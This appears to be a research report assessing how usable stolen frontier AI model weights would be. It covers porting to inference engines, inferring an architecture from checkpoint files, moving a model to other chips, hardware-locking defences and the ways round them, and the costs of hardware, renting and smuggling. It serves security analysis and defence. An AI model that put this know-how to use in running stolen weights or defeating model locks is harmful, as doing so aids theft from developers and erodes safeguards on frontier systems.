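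SGLang worked, although its developers had marked their H200 instructions as unverified. It used 103 GB per accelerator. local0state had to fix two problems unrelated to K3's design. The machines used different names for their network connections, and 16 processes were overwriting one another's temporary files. The model then took 13 minutes to start.

K3 then generated 16.8 tokens per second for one user, enough for a 500-token answer in half a minute. With 54 requests at once, it generated about 147 tokens per second in total, and the median request took a minute. vLLM's figure for one user is 118 tokens per second, seven times as fast, on 16 much newer accelerators. local0state attributes most of the difference to the H200, which has to convert K3's four-bit weights before it can calculate with them.

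Despite these speeds, the setup had little room for agents. Its cache could hold about 309,000 tokens across all conversations, or 5,700 each for 54 users. An agent conversation of 500,000 tokens, like the one in the earlier calculation, would not fit. An agent that condensed its notes at 300,000 tokens, as Moonshot AI's did on BrowseComp, would fit, but only one at a time. The limit was partly due to settings. SGLang's instructions left 15% of each accelerator's memory outside the space for weights and cache, and reserving less would have made the cache considerably larger.

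local0state needed no help from Moonshot AI beyond what it had published. A recipient of a stolen model wouldn't find instructions for it, even unverified ones, until somebody else had written the port.

### DeepSeek V4's release day

Accounts differ on whether any engine supported DeepSeek V4 when it came out on 24 April 2026. In *Deepseek V4 released*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one user complained of "basically no day-0 support from anyone" and expected to wait about a week. Other users then found that vLLM had published instructions and a Docker image. A newsletter, *deepseek v4 gets real*, dates vLLM's support to version 0.22.0, which came out later.

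On release day, vLLM's developers announced support for both V4 models, the 1.6-trillion-parameter Pro and the 284-billion-parameter Flash, with a command for running Pro on eight B200 or B300 accelerators. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) announced the same for SGLang, and NVIDIA confirms that both engines had instructions ready. But vLLM's support was at first available only in a special image. The developers merged it into the main code on 27 April, according to ivanium's *DeepSeek V4 Rebased* (2026), and users of the numbered versions had to wait for the next release. The forum user had probably looked only at a numbered version.

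The same user thought that DeepSeek had not worked with any of the major engines. This seems unlikely, because vLLM's announcement thanks DeepSeek's leadership for its "trust and support", and nobody could have written such a complicated port in a day.

Most of the complication is in V4's attention. Conventional attention reads the whole KV cache for every new token. V3.2 added an indexer, a small component that scores the earlier tokens and picks the 2,048 most relevant for attention to read. V4 also compresses the cache itself:

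- About half of its layers combine the cache into one entry for every 4 tokens, and an indexer picks 512 of those entries.
- The remaining layers combine it into one entry for every 128 tokens. A million tokens then leave only about 8,000 entries, few enough to read them all.
- Attention also reads the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because the newest ones may not have a finished compressed entry yet.

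vLLM's developers estimate that this reduces the cache for a million-token conversation from about 90 GB to 10 GB. But an engine designed for one kind of cache must now manage five, each with its own size and rate of growth. The developers arranged the five caches to fit three sizes of memory block, and combined many small calculations that would otherwise have left the accelerators idle. They could reuse some of their earlier work on V3.2.

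### V3.2 and V4 in llama.cpp

llama.cpp's maintainers had no such head start. They added V3.2's sparse attention in late May 2026. Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) dates V3.2 to the previous December, which makes the delay nearly six months. It was eight months if the count starts with the experimental version that introduced this attention in September 2025. By the time official support arrived, DeepSeek had already replaced the model.

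V4 took less time, but still between seven and fourteen weeks. Techyon's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Integration Begins in llama.cpp via Pull Request #24162* describes the official port as experimental and unfinished around 10 June. 0dev's *llama.cpp b10228 Released with Support for DeepSeek-V4 MTP and DSpark* reports that the maintainers were adding speedups for V4 by 2 August, so basic support must have come before then. Techyon and 0dev are weak sources, but approximate dates are enough here.

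Nobody had to wait that long to run V4, because several volunteers published forks. One fork added five new operations to llama.cpp, and the Hugging Face user teamblobfish offered compressed versions of Flash for it. On a Mac with an M3 Ultra chip, nearly all of these versions ran at 22 to 24 tokens per second. The 8-bit version was almost as fast as the smallest, despite being five times its size. If fetching the weights from memory had been the bottleneck, the smaller versions would have run much faster. teamblobfish attributes the limit to V4's new operations. The speed limits calculated earlier from memory bandwidth are therefore optimistic for a new port, even on a home computer.

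Pro was much harder to run. teamblobfish compressed it to 535 GB and loaded it on a Mac with 512 GB of memory, where it generated 0.18 tokens per second. At that rate, a 500-token answer takes 46 minutes. The Mac's graphics processor ran out of memory for intermediate results, so the main processor ran the whole model and read some of the weights from disk. The model still called a weather tool correctly when asked about Paris.

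A fork can also appear to work when it doesn't. *Running DeepSeek V4 Flash on AMD Strix Halo* (2026) describes an attempt on 30 May to run Flash on a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. The author combined one volunteer's fork with teamblobfish's compressed files, which were made for a different fork. The fork and the files used different names for many parts of the model, so the author changed more than twenty lines of code until all 1,325 parts loaded, and then fixed a crash in the graphics code. But when asked what 2 + 2 is, the model produced a marker for the start of its reasoning, followed by a row of "<" characters.

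The repetition probably came from a remaining error in the patched code. The author counted the result as a success and blamed the repetition on extreme compression, but teamblobfish reports that the same compressed version passed a tool-calling test in the fork it was made for. Matching the names of the parts doesn't guarantee that the engine combines them correctly. Someone with a published model can find such an error by comparing the port's output with that of the developer's code, but someone with stolen weights might see the same row of symbols and be unable to tell whether the port, the compression or the files were at fault.

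### Why some ports take months

New attention methods cause the longest delays because they affect many parts of an engine besides the attention calculation. An engine reuses the cache when two conversations start the same way, moves it between machines and discards it when memory runs short. When a model stores something other than one entry per token, developers have to revise all of these features, as vLLM's developers did for K3. Other new designs are easier to support. For example, vLLM's developers didn't explain V4's new way of connecting layers because they considered it a simple change.

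New number formats tie a model to recent hardware. Before trying the desktop computer, the Strix Halo author tried to run Flash with DeepSeek's own code on four Nvidia P40 accelerators from 2016. The P40s couldn't run even basic calculations, because the current version of PyTorch, the software library the code depends on, no longer supports such old chips. The P40 also has no circuits for the 8-bit and 4-bit formats that V4 uses. teamblobfish's fork can imitate the 8-bit format in software on somewhat newer accelerators, but nobody had tested this when the page appeared. The H200 deployment had a milder form of the same problem. It worked, but converting K3's weights slowed it down.

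A shortage of volunteers and a lack of coordination between them also slow the work. The official change for V3.2 credits only three people, who may include its main author. More people worked on V4, but on separate forks that used different names for the same parts and suited different hardware. The fork that teamblobfish used had no code for AMD graphics chips, so the Strix Halo author had to use another one. Its developers had offered their code to llama.cpp's maintainers, but the proposal was closed without being added to the official version.

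Official support is a higher standard than a recipient needs. Maintainers want code that works on many kinds of hardware, doesn't break other models and won't be a burden for years. A criminal group needs one fork that runs one model on the machine it has. The six months for V3.2 are therefore a poor estimate of how long stolen weights would remain unusable. The dates of the first working forks are a better one, but only for models whose architecture is public.

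### From a working port to an efficient one

The first version of a serving tool that supports a new model can need far more hardware than a later version. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* compares SGLang's release-day version for V4 Pro, from April, with the version from June. At about 50 tokens per second for each user, the April version handled around 2,200 tokens per second per accelerator, and the June version around 11,200. The April version therefore needed about five times as many accelerators for the same work.

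Developers of closed models have their own serving software, which a thief may not get. The public substitutes are now good, at least for models that resemble the published ones. With K3's weights, Moonshot AI released its fast attention code, a library for passing data between experts on different accelerators, and tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Programmer Shikhar Mishra then rewrote part of the attention code to run faster on the older H100 accelerator, and vLLM's developers tested the changes on new hardware and adopted them within a day.

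The improvements also help with other models. vLLM's new cache works for any model that mixes K3's kind of attention with the conventional kind, so a stolen model with a similar mixture would be easier to serve now than before K3's release. Chip companies also do some of this work. Separate plug-ins let vLLM run V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips and Cambricon's MLU chips, which would help a recipient in China who couldn't get enough Nvidia accelerators. If a closed model uses an unpublished kind of attention, the recipient still has to write fast code for that part, but can take the rest of the engine from vLLM or SGLang.

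### Paid teams and coding agents

A state or a large company could assign several experienced engineers to a port full-time, with a single goal and no outside reviewers to satisfy. There is no public record of such a team porting a large model without help from its developer. The nearest case is DwarfStar 4 (DS4), an engine that the programmer antirez, creator of the Redis database, wrote solely for V4 Flash. BestHub's *Redis Founder Crafts DeepSeek V4 AI Inference Engine, Node.js Star Applauds* dates DS4's announcement to 7 May, 13 days after V4's release and about a month before the official llama.cpp port was usable.

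antirez built DS4 in a week and says this would have been impossible without GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its documentation, as BestHub quotes it, says that GPT-5.5 assisted heavily while people led the ideas, testing and debugging. The engine stores the experts at two bits and most other parts at eight, so Flash fits on a computer with 96 or 128 GB of memory. It handles only one request at a time, and Flash is less than a fifth the size of Pro. DS4 is therefore good evidence that one skilled person with an AI model can write a port for personal use in a week or two, but it doesn't show that the same person could build an efficient service for a trillion-parameter model.

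AI models can help with that harder job too. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of one of its models by 80% and another by 20%. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the company credited efficiency gains, including improvements GPT-5.6 Sol had made to OpenAI's serving code. OpenAI's engineers had a large advantage over a thief because they knew exactly how those models worked. But a recipient who got a stolen frontier model running, even slowly, could have it work on speeding up its own port without needing anyone else's permission or service.

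Neither example shows how well AI models can write a port without documentation. antirez had DeepSeek's published code and report, as well as llama.cpp's code for low-precision arithmetic, and copied some of the llama.cpp code directly into DS4. The ds4.c documentation calls llama.cpp's work "an essential reference". A recipient of stolen weights could also download llama.cpp, but might have no description of the model from its developer.

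## Running weights whose architecture and chips are not documented

Someone who gets a closed model's weights without its code has to work out the missing parts and then make the model run on whatever chips are available. Nobody has publicly reported doing this with a frontier model, so the evidence comes from what model files contain, a few attempts on small models that Google ships in a closed format, and developers who run one model on several kinds of chip.

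### What the files reveal

A checkpoint is a long list of arrays (grids of numbers), each with a size and usually a name. The sizes alone reveal a good deal about the model. For example, the array that turns tokens into numbers has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so its number of rows shows the vocabulary size. Some files also include labels that describe the architecture in much more detail. Ollama's *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the download page for an open-weight model, shows labels giving the architecture's name, its 52 layers, 32 attention heads and 128 experts, and even a tiny constant used to rescale numbers between steps. A closed developer's internal files may lack these labels, because its code already contains the information.

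Without labels, the sizes leave several things open. Nemotron's 32 heads use 128 numbers each, or 4,096 in total, and an array of that size would fit 64 heads of 64 numbers equally well. Sizes show how many experts a model has, but not how many it uses for each token or how it weighs their outputs. They also give no clue to the activation function, a fixed formula that the model applies to individual numbers between multiplications. The formula has no weights of its own, so it leaves no array behind. Three common activation functions give similar results:

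| Input | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | −0.004 | −0.16 | 0.84 | 3.00 |
| SiLU | −0.14 | −0.27 | 0.73 | 2.86 |

An engine that uses the wrong function still runs, because all three functions accept any number. But every layer then gets slightly different inputs from the ones it had in training, and the errors can build up over dozens of layers.

A mistake that stops the model from loading is easier to deal with than one that doesn't, because the recipient knows about it. *Sharing a Swift port of Gemma 4 for mlx-swift-lm* describes both kinds. The code for Google's earlier Gemma 3 failed to load the Gemma 4 weights because the two models differ in structure. With a faulty chat template, the model loaded but wrote nonsense, because the template silently corrupted the prompt. The recipient can't infer the right template from the sizes of the weight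 arrays.

Nonsense output is still a clear sign of a fault, but a subtler mistake might lower scores on hard problems by only a few points. A recipient could easily miss that without published scores to compare against.

### Months or millions of years

A user on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, asked *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*. The question concerned an unreleased frontier model with no public information about its design.

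One person answered that the arrays and their names would reveal quite a lot about the design. If the model used a standard activation function throughout, trying the usual candidates wouldn't take long. But this person thought a frontier model has too many arrays, and so too many possible combinations, for anyone to work out the whole design by brute force.

The worry that a bigger model's architecture is harder to reconstruct seems overstated, because large models repeat the same parts. K3 has 93 layers but only two kinds of attention, and the 896 experts in a layer all have the same form. The difficulty depends on how many different kinds of part a model has and how unfamiliar they are, and a bigger model doesn't necessarily have more kinds.

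Another answer put the work at between "many person-months" and "millions of person-years", depending on how many new ideas the design contains. Most of that time would go into reinventing the developer's algorithms. For comparison, it mentioned that getting Google's Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort even with a paper and a (faulty) implementation.

The upper end of this range is hard to believe. A developer with 5,000 employees would need 200 years to put in a million person-years, so if the estimate were right, working out the design would take far more labour than inventing it did. A recipient also starts with finished weights, which the inventors did not have. The weights predict ordinary text well only if the calculation around them is nearly right, so the recipient can tell a better guess about the design from a worse one.

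The lower end is more plausible for a design close to the published ones. Twenty person-months is two months' work for a team of ten, which a state or a large company could easily spare. It could take an individual most of two years, although AI models can now do much of the programming. Nobody outside the closed developers can estimate the time for a design with several unpublished ideas, because it depends on what those ideas are.

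### Whether the code comes with the weights

The person who gave the range also called the scenario unrealistic, because a thief who can take the weights can probably take important parts of the code too. A reply in the same thread adds that the architecture is then not very hard to figure out.

This is a good argument about the thief, but a recipient gets only what the thief passes on. NovelAI's source code leaked along with its models, whereas the employee who leaked miqu passed on a model that llama.cpp could already run. A thief who sells a frontier model has reason to include the code, because a buyer will pay little for files that don't work and the code adds almost nothing to a download of several terabytes. But an insider who grabs the weights in a hurry might not have the code, and a thief who fears being identified might leave out anything that shows where in the company the files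 came from.

Stolen code might not run outside the developer's data centres either. DeepSeek considered publishing its full in-house inference engine but gave two technical reasons against it. The engine was based on a version of vLLM more than a year old, heavily customised for DeepSeek's own models, and it depended on the company's internal infrastructure. Digital Watch's *AI firm DeepSeek opens up on model deployment tech* reports that the company decided to share selected components as separate libraries instead.

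Recipients can benefit from the developer's engine without running it. They can read its code to learn which operations the model uses, and in what order, then write a port for vLLM or llama.cpp. They can ignore much of the rest. For example, ZenML's *Scaling Frontier AI Models on Google Cloud TPU Infrastructure* describes custom software that Anthropic uses to schedule work across its large fleet of TPUs, which would be useless to someone with two servers. A small part of the code could therefore save most of the work, if it is the part that defines the model.

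### Gemini Nano and Gemma 3n

Google's Chrome browser can download Gemini Nano, a small language model that runs on the user's own computer. Google hasn't published the model in an open format, but the weights are on the user's disk, so it is one of the few closed models that outsiders can reverse-engineer.

On 16 June 2024, wave-on-discord (2024) uploaded a copy of the files, including 1.78 GB of weights, to Hugging Face as *gemini-nano*. *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, another uploaded copy, explains how to run the model in MediaPipe, Google's free software for running models on phones and computers. Outsiders didn't need to understand the architecture because Google's own software already did the calculation. Google has since opened the underlying engine to developers as well, according to its *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch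 with LiteRT-LM*.

Running Gemini Nano without Google's software proved much harder. *Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2*, uploaded to Hugging Face by the user QuietImpostor, contains a version of the weights converted into the open format that most tools read. It has 6.49 GB of weights, a complete tokenizer and a configuration file of only 216 bytes. Johntaber asked for a compressed version in *QuietImpostor/Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2*, but the volunteer who tried to make one found that the configuration didn't name an architecture. Somebody then explained that "the code to run the model doesn't exist yet".

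Another user got an error message when trying to load an earlier conversion. In that discussion, Dev68's *Error when running*, someone replied that people planned to get it working but "haven't gotten far". In *how to quantize to GGUF quantization*, one user asked what was stopping volunteers from writing the code themselves, and another answered that it would be extremely hard. None of these users reported a working port.

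Gemma 3n is a better test, because people badly wanted to run it. Google released a preview on 20 May 2025, only in a compiled format for its own software. *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* (Gonzalez and Shivanna, 2025) described the model as having a new architecture. Hugging Face's *Gemma 3n fully available in the open-source ecosystem!* (2025) dates the full release, with support in llama.cpp and the other main tools, to 26 June. Volunteers therefore had 37 days to get the model running in those tools before the full release.

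The programmer antimatter15 made the most progress, as SourcePulse's *reverse-engineering-gemma-3n* summarises. antimatter15 used Claude and Gemini to interpret the compiled operations and draft equivalent code. This identified several of the new features:

- The model keeps a separate set of numbers for each token in each layer and fetches them from storage when needed, which halves the memory it uses.
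- Some layers replace a large array with the product of two narrow ones, which cuts the parameters and calculation for that step about sixteenfold.
- The first and last steps of the model share the same weights.

However, the drafted code never became a working version. In *gemma-3n-E2B-prototype-pytorch*, h4shy published a separate conversion with some placeholder values and described it as "not readily functional". Even after the official release, some converted files didn't work properly, and Unsloth's *Gemma 3n* guide mentions fixing them.

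These attempts suggest that a stolen frontier model might be very hard to run. The volunteers struggled even though their models were small enough to test in seconds on a home computer, and Gemma 3n's files contained the sequence of operations in compiled form, which a bare checkpoint lacks. Still, I would expect a paid team with current AI models to do much better, though no public case confirms it. The volunteers were a handful of hobbyists working in their spare time, and they had little reason to finish because Gemini Nano already ran in Google's software and everyone expected an official version of Gemma 3n. The AI models that helped antimatter15 were also from mid-2025 and were far worse at programming than today's.

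Official releases also tend to cut such experiments short. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b appeared on Hugging Face early (skadamat, *OpenAI Leaks 120B Open Model on Hugging Face*). OpenAI soon published the model, on 5 August 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*), so outsiders no longer had to work out how to run it.

### Moving to other chips

Weights are numbers, and any chip that can multiply can use them. The optimized code that runs them is less portable, because code written for an Nvidia accelerator won't run on a Google TPU or on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Anthropic serves Claude on all three. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company's "strict equivalence standards" for these platforms, which are meant to give customers the same quality on each.

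Outsiders often can't tell which chips a closed model was trained on. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly used Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips over several generations of models. Neither says which chips it used to train each model. This is less of a problem for a recipient of the weights than it sounds, because a developer that uses Nvidia chips must have code for them, and most public tools support Nvidia chips best.

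Still, keeping the versions equivalent is difficult. In August and September 2025, three faults made Claude's answers worse, and McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, gave Anthropic's account of them. One had nothing to do with the type of chip. It sent some requests to servers set up for longer conversations, and at the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The other two occurred on TPUs:

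- A wrong setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.
- A change to the code that picks the next token exposed an error in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so they could disagree about which token was the most likely. In some cases the most likely token dropped out altogether.

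The compiler fault was particularly hard to find because it came and went depending on what else the chip was calculating and whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic's tests missed the drop in quality, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company introduced the fault on 25 August and removed it from Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September.

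Anthropic's engineers had the source code, two other platforms to compare with and many customer complaints. A recipient who moved a stolen model to unfamiliar chips would have none of these and might never find such a fault. But the recipient might not need to find it, because Claude remained a working product throughout. A stray Thai character is embarrassing for a company that sells answers, but it would only be a minor nuisance for a criminal unless it appeared in a program.

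Compiler errors are also common. SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes running 50 Claude agents at a time to find them in a widely used compiler's code for AMD graphics chips. The agents found one every four minutes. Most were less serious than the errors an older automated method finds, but the experiment suggests that a recipient could use an AI model for much of the search.

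It is harder to find out how long a port takes, because companies announce finished ports without saying when they began. A recipient in China could start from the vLLM plug-ins for Huawei and Cambricon chips and find engineers experienced in this work. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that by early 2026 Zhipu and China Telecom had each announced a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. My guess is that a team like those companies' would need weeks to get a known architecture running on different chips, and longer to make it fast.

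The slowdown from imitating a missing number format in software is easier to measure. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) measured it for a 2.7-billion-parameter language model on an Nvidia A6000. The model read 3,505 tokens per second when the chip did the 8-bit arithmetic directly and 1,865 when software imitated it with 32-bit arithmetic. Halving the speed would double a company's serving costs, but it would matter little to someone who wants only a few answers. K3's sevenfold slowdown on H200s suggests that the loss can be worse in practice, though the number format was not the only cause.

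### Tying a model to its hardware

Clifford and colleagues measured this slowdown because they were looking for ways to make a stolen model work badly, or not at all, on any hardware except the owner's. They assume an attacker who has the weights and knows the architecture but lacks the authorised chips, much like the recipient of a complete theft.

Their "soft" locks leave the model usable but make it slower or less accurate on other hardware. One kind trains the model to work in one number format and fail in another, by minimising:

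loss = error in the permitted format + λ × (ε − error in the forbidden format)²

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second pushes the error in the forbidden format towards a high target, ε, and λ sets how strongly it does so. Clifford and colleagues set ε to 5, which is worse than guessing, since a model that guesses evenly among ten categories has an error of about 2.3.

In the best case, an image classifier scored 91% in a 16-bit format and about 10% after conversion to 8-bit whole numbers. But the method failed when both formats had 8 bits. The classifier lost 39 points in the permitted format and scored only 7 points lower in the forbidden one, so most of the accuracy loss also affected the model's owner.

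A soft lock could be a nuisance for home users if it stopped them from compressing a stolen 16-bit model to four bits, but it wouldn't be permanent. Clifford and colleagues also built locks that make a model fail when someone sets part of its weights to zero. They could undo most of the damage from one version with about five passes through the training data, though milder versions were harder to undo. Adding random noise to the weights also helped in some cases. A recipient can also imitate the permitted format in software, though the model then runs more slowly.

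"Hard" locks scramble the weights with a key derived from the chip. One such key is the number of clock cycles a chip takes to do a long series of additions. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, and chips of the same design tend to give the same value. Anybody who owns that type of chip can therefore unlock the model, which makes the lock nearly useless if the developer runs on Nvidia accelerators that thousands of other companies own.

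A stronger key uses the pattern of ones and zeros that appears in a chip's memory when it powers up, which can differ from chip to chip. Clifford and colleagues consider this key infeasible to break without the chip. But the developer then needs a separately scrambled copy for each chip or group of chips, and a new one whenever a chip fails. The lock also doesn't protect a copy that the thief took before the developer scrambled it. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that none of their methods provides security on its own, and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and the right access could get around them.

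The hard locks were tested on an image classifier with roughly 11 million parameters; K3 has about 250,000 times as many. Scrambling should work on a model of any size because it is essentially encryption, but nobody has shown what managing the keys would cost across many AI data centres.

No developer has publicly said that it locks a frontier model to its chips, and Anthropic's experience suggests why one might not want to. Anthropic works hard to make Claude behave the same on three kinds of chip, which lets it use whatever capacity it can get. Locking Claude to one kind would remove that flexibility, and a lock that allowed all three would let anyone who could rent one of them run the model.

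## Who can get the hardware, and who can use the model without it

Someone with the weights, working code and the right type of chip still needs enough memory to hold the model. We use Kimi K3 to estimate the cost because its size is public and people have run it on several kinds of machine. The hypothetical 10-trillion-parameter model needs about three times as much memory as K3 at four bits, so the smaller set-ups below would cost roughly three times as much for that model.

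### Three set-ups and their prices

The cheapest set-up is a server with about 2 TB of ordinary memory and no accelerator. Most of its cost is memory, which became very expensive in 2026. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the roughly 75 TB of memory in Nvidia's newest rack costs $2 million. At that price, about $27 per gigabyte, 2 TB would cost about $54,000. This figure is rough because the rack uses different types of memory from an ordinary server. The rest of the server might add about $10,000.

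The 435% in the headline is the increase in the memory bill. Part of the increase may be due to the newer rack having more memory, but if prices alone were responsible, the same 2 TB would have cost about $10,000 before. The shortage raises the cost of the cheapest set-up by the largest proportion, because memory makes up about four-fifths of its cost and only a quarter of the rack's.

Featherless, a company that hosts open-weight models, estimates that such a server can generate at most 11 tokens per second, but it assumes that all the weights are four-bit. For K3 as released, the limit is closer to 4 tokens per second.

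The next set-up is one or two machines with eight accelerators each. IntuitionLabs lists August 2026 prices of $320,000 to $420,000 for a machine with eight H200s and $400,000 to $500,000 for one with eight B200s. K3 needs two machines of either type, but it fits in one machine with eight of the newer B300s. Cyfuture Cloud's *Expected NVIDIA B300 GPU Price and Server Cost in 2026* estimates that a B300 machine costs $400,000 to $500,000 or more, which makes it the cheapest way to run the uncompressed K3 at a comfortable speed.

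A buyer could get a linked cluster of the size Moonshot AI recommends by buying one of Nvidia's racks of 72 GB300 accelerators. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* estimates the price at about $5 million, based on recent purchase orders, and cites Tom's Hardware for a figure of $6 to $6.5 million. The rack needs liquid cooling and about 140 kW of power, which is more than a hundred American homes use on average. AlgeriaTech's *A Single Rack With More Compute Than Entire Data Centers* points out that buildings designed for air cooling can't house it without a refit.

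| | 2 TB server without accelerators | Two machines with eight H200s each | One machine with eight B300s | Rack of 72 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | roughly $65,000 | $640,000–840,000 | around $500,000 | $5–6.5 million |
| Rent per hour | about $13 in 2025 | $48–69 | $28–87 | $310–1,300 |
| K3's speed for one user | at most 4 tokens/s | 17 tokens/s | about 111 tokens/s | 118 tokens/s, using 16 of the 72 |

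The server's rent is Amazon's list price for a 2 TB machine from before the worst of the memory shortage. The other rents vary because the cheapest offers are often for "spot" capacity, which the provider can take back at any time. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists B300s from $3.51 an hour each, while EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a market rate of $10.85 for late November.

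GPU rental prices have risen steeply this year. In June, CFi.CN's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, reported that the hourly price of a B200 was rising from $2.63 to $5.10. EconoTimes put it at $9.52 in November. The two sources may measure prices differently, but the rise is clear. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes of the tight supply, because both are renting as much as they can.

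This raises the estimated cost of a criminal group's two hundred hacking tasks from about $850, at SemiAnalysis' lowest August rate, to about $4,100, at the November rate for B300s. Both figures are for writing 10 million tokens on 16 accelerators. The higher one is still a small expense for an organised group.

Availability may be a bigger problem than price. CFi.CN reported in June that every type of accelerator had sold out for on-demand rental, and that buyers of 1,000 accelerators faced a wait of 12 to 15 months. A recipient who needs only eight accelerators has a much better chance of finding them.

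### States with large AI data centres

The United States and China could each run many copies of a stolen model of this size, but the United States could use it more heavily. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%, less than that of any one of those five.

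The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's total of somewhat under two million H100-equivalents. The total is only slightly more than the roughly 1.7 million that OpenAI alone could use at the time.

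China's own chips won't close this gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, together having less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Huawei has responded to the shortage by making two versions of its newest chip. One uses slower, more plentiful memory and is meant for prefill. The other, the 950DT, has the fast memory that decode needs, and Epoch expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of these this year.

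Even that is plenty to hold a stolen model. If each chip has 96 GB of memory, as most probably will, three eight-chip machines can hold K3 with some room for conversations, and a year's output of the 950DT would be enough for about 13,000 copies. Huawei also sells the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its chips with 128 GB of memory each. The total, 49 TB, is more than twice what the hypothetical 10-trillion-parameter model needs at 16 bits.

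Running costs needn't be much higher in China either, at least for a few users. Epoch guesses that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. The B300 has nearly seven times the computing speed but only twice the memory bandwidth, so a dollar buys about the same bandwidth from either company, and therefore about the same writing speed for one user. Huawei's disadvantage is much larger when agents read a lot of text or thousands of people use the model at once, and its less mature software makes all of these comparisons worse for it in practice.

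A Chinese buyer may not need Huawei hardware. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the US government announced in December 2025 that it would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Sixteen H200s, or two machines, are enough to run K3. Smuggled chips often cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the two machines might cost $1.1 to $1.5 million on the grey market. Grey-market vendors have described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, so an order for 16 would hardly stand out. Reselling controlled chips isn't illegal inside China.

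### States without large AI data centres

Most countries have very little AI hardware. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) mapped where the big cloud companies keep their accelerators. It distinguished countries with chips suited to training models, countries whose chips are better suited to running them, and "Compute Desert" countries with none. A later count, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found 24 countries in the first group and nine in the second. Brazil was the only one in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

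The distinction between training and running matters little to a recipient of stolen weights. The map also covers only public clouds, so it omits machines that a ministry or university bought for itself. Almost any government could afford a $500,000 machine and house it in an ordinary server room with good power and cooling.

A poor state that wants more than this generally has to rent from foreign companies. Of the 132 cloud sites with AI chips in the study, American companies run 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies the other six, according to The Decoder. A government is unlikely to want to run a stolen American model on an American company's computers. A Chinese provider might object less, but it could then see what the government was doing and perhaps copy the weights. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* mentions reports that African policymakers were negotiating with Huawei to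 convert existing data centres to its chips, which would give them machines of their own.

States under an American arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, can't legally buy Nvidia machines, however much they can pay. But smugglers supply Russia as well as China, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). Banerjee argues that Russia has too few GPUs to sell a stolen model at a profit, but it could still have enough to run one for itself.

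Export controls stop large purchases much better than small ones. One Chinese broker's $120 million order was so big that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the installation in person. But checks can fail even at that scale. American prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues diverted $2.5 billion of equipment to China and used dummy machines to pass audits. If large smuggling operations can go on for a year or more, a government that wants a single machine will probably get it.

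### Renting, and who checks the customer

Companies, criminals and individuals can rent the hardware instead of buying it. Vast.ai, a marketplace for accelerators, advertises machines that can run K3, along with ready-made software to start the model, and charges only for the time used. A stolen model would need its own code but could run on the same machines.

Per token, renting whole machines still costs far more than buying answers from Moonshot AI. The rental firm Lambda ran K3 on two machines with eight B200s each. Together they generated 298 tokens per second across 32 simultaneous requests, while processing four times as many input tokens. At November rents, a million output tokens and the accompanying input would cost about $142. Moonshot AI would charge $27 for the same input and output, before its discount for repeated input. Lambda's set-up also limited each conversation to about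 49,000 tokens, too few for many agent tasks.

American rules on who may rent chips have focused on China. Fortune (2025) reports, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the results home. At the time, American export rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Someone could carry stolen weights to rented chips abroad in the same way.

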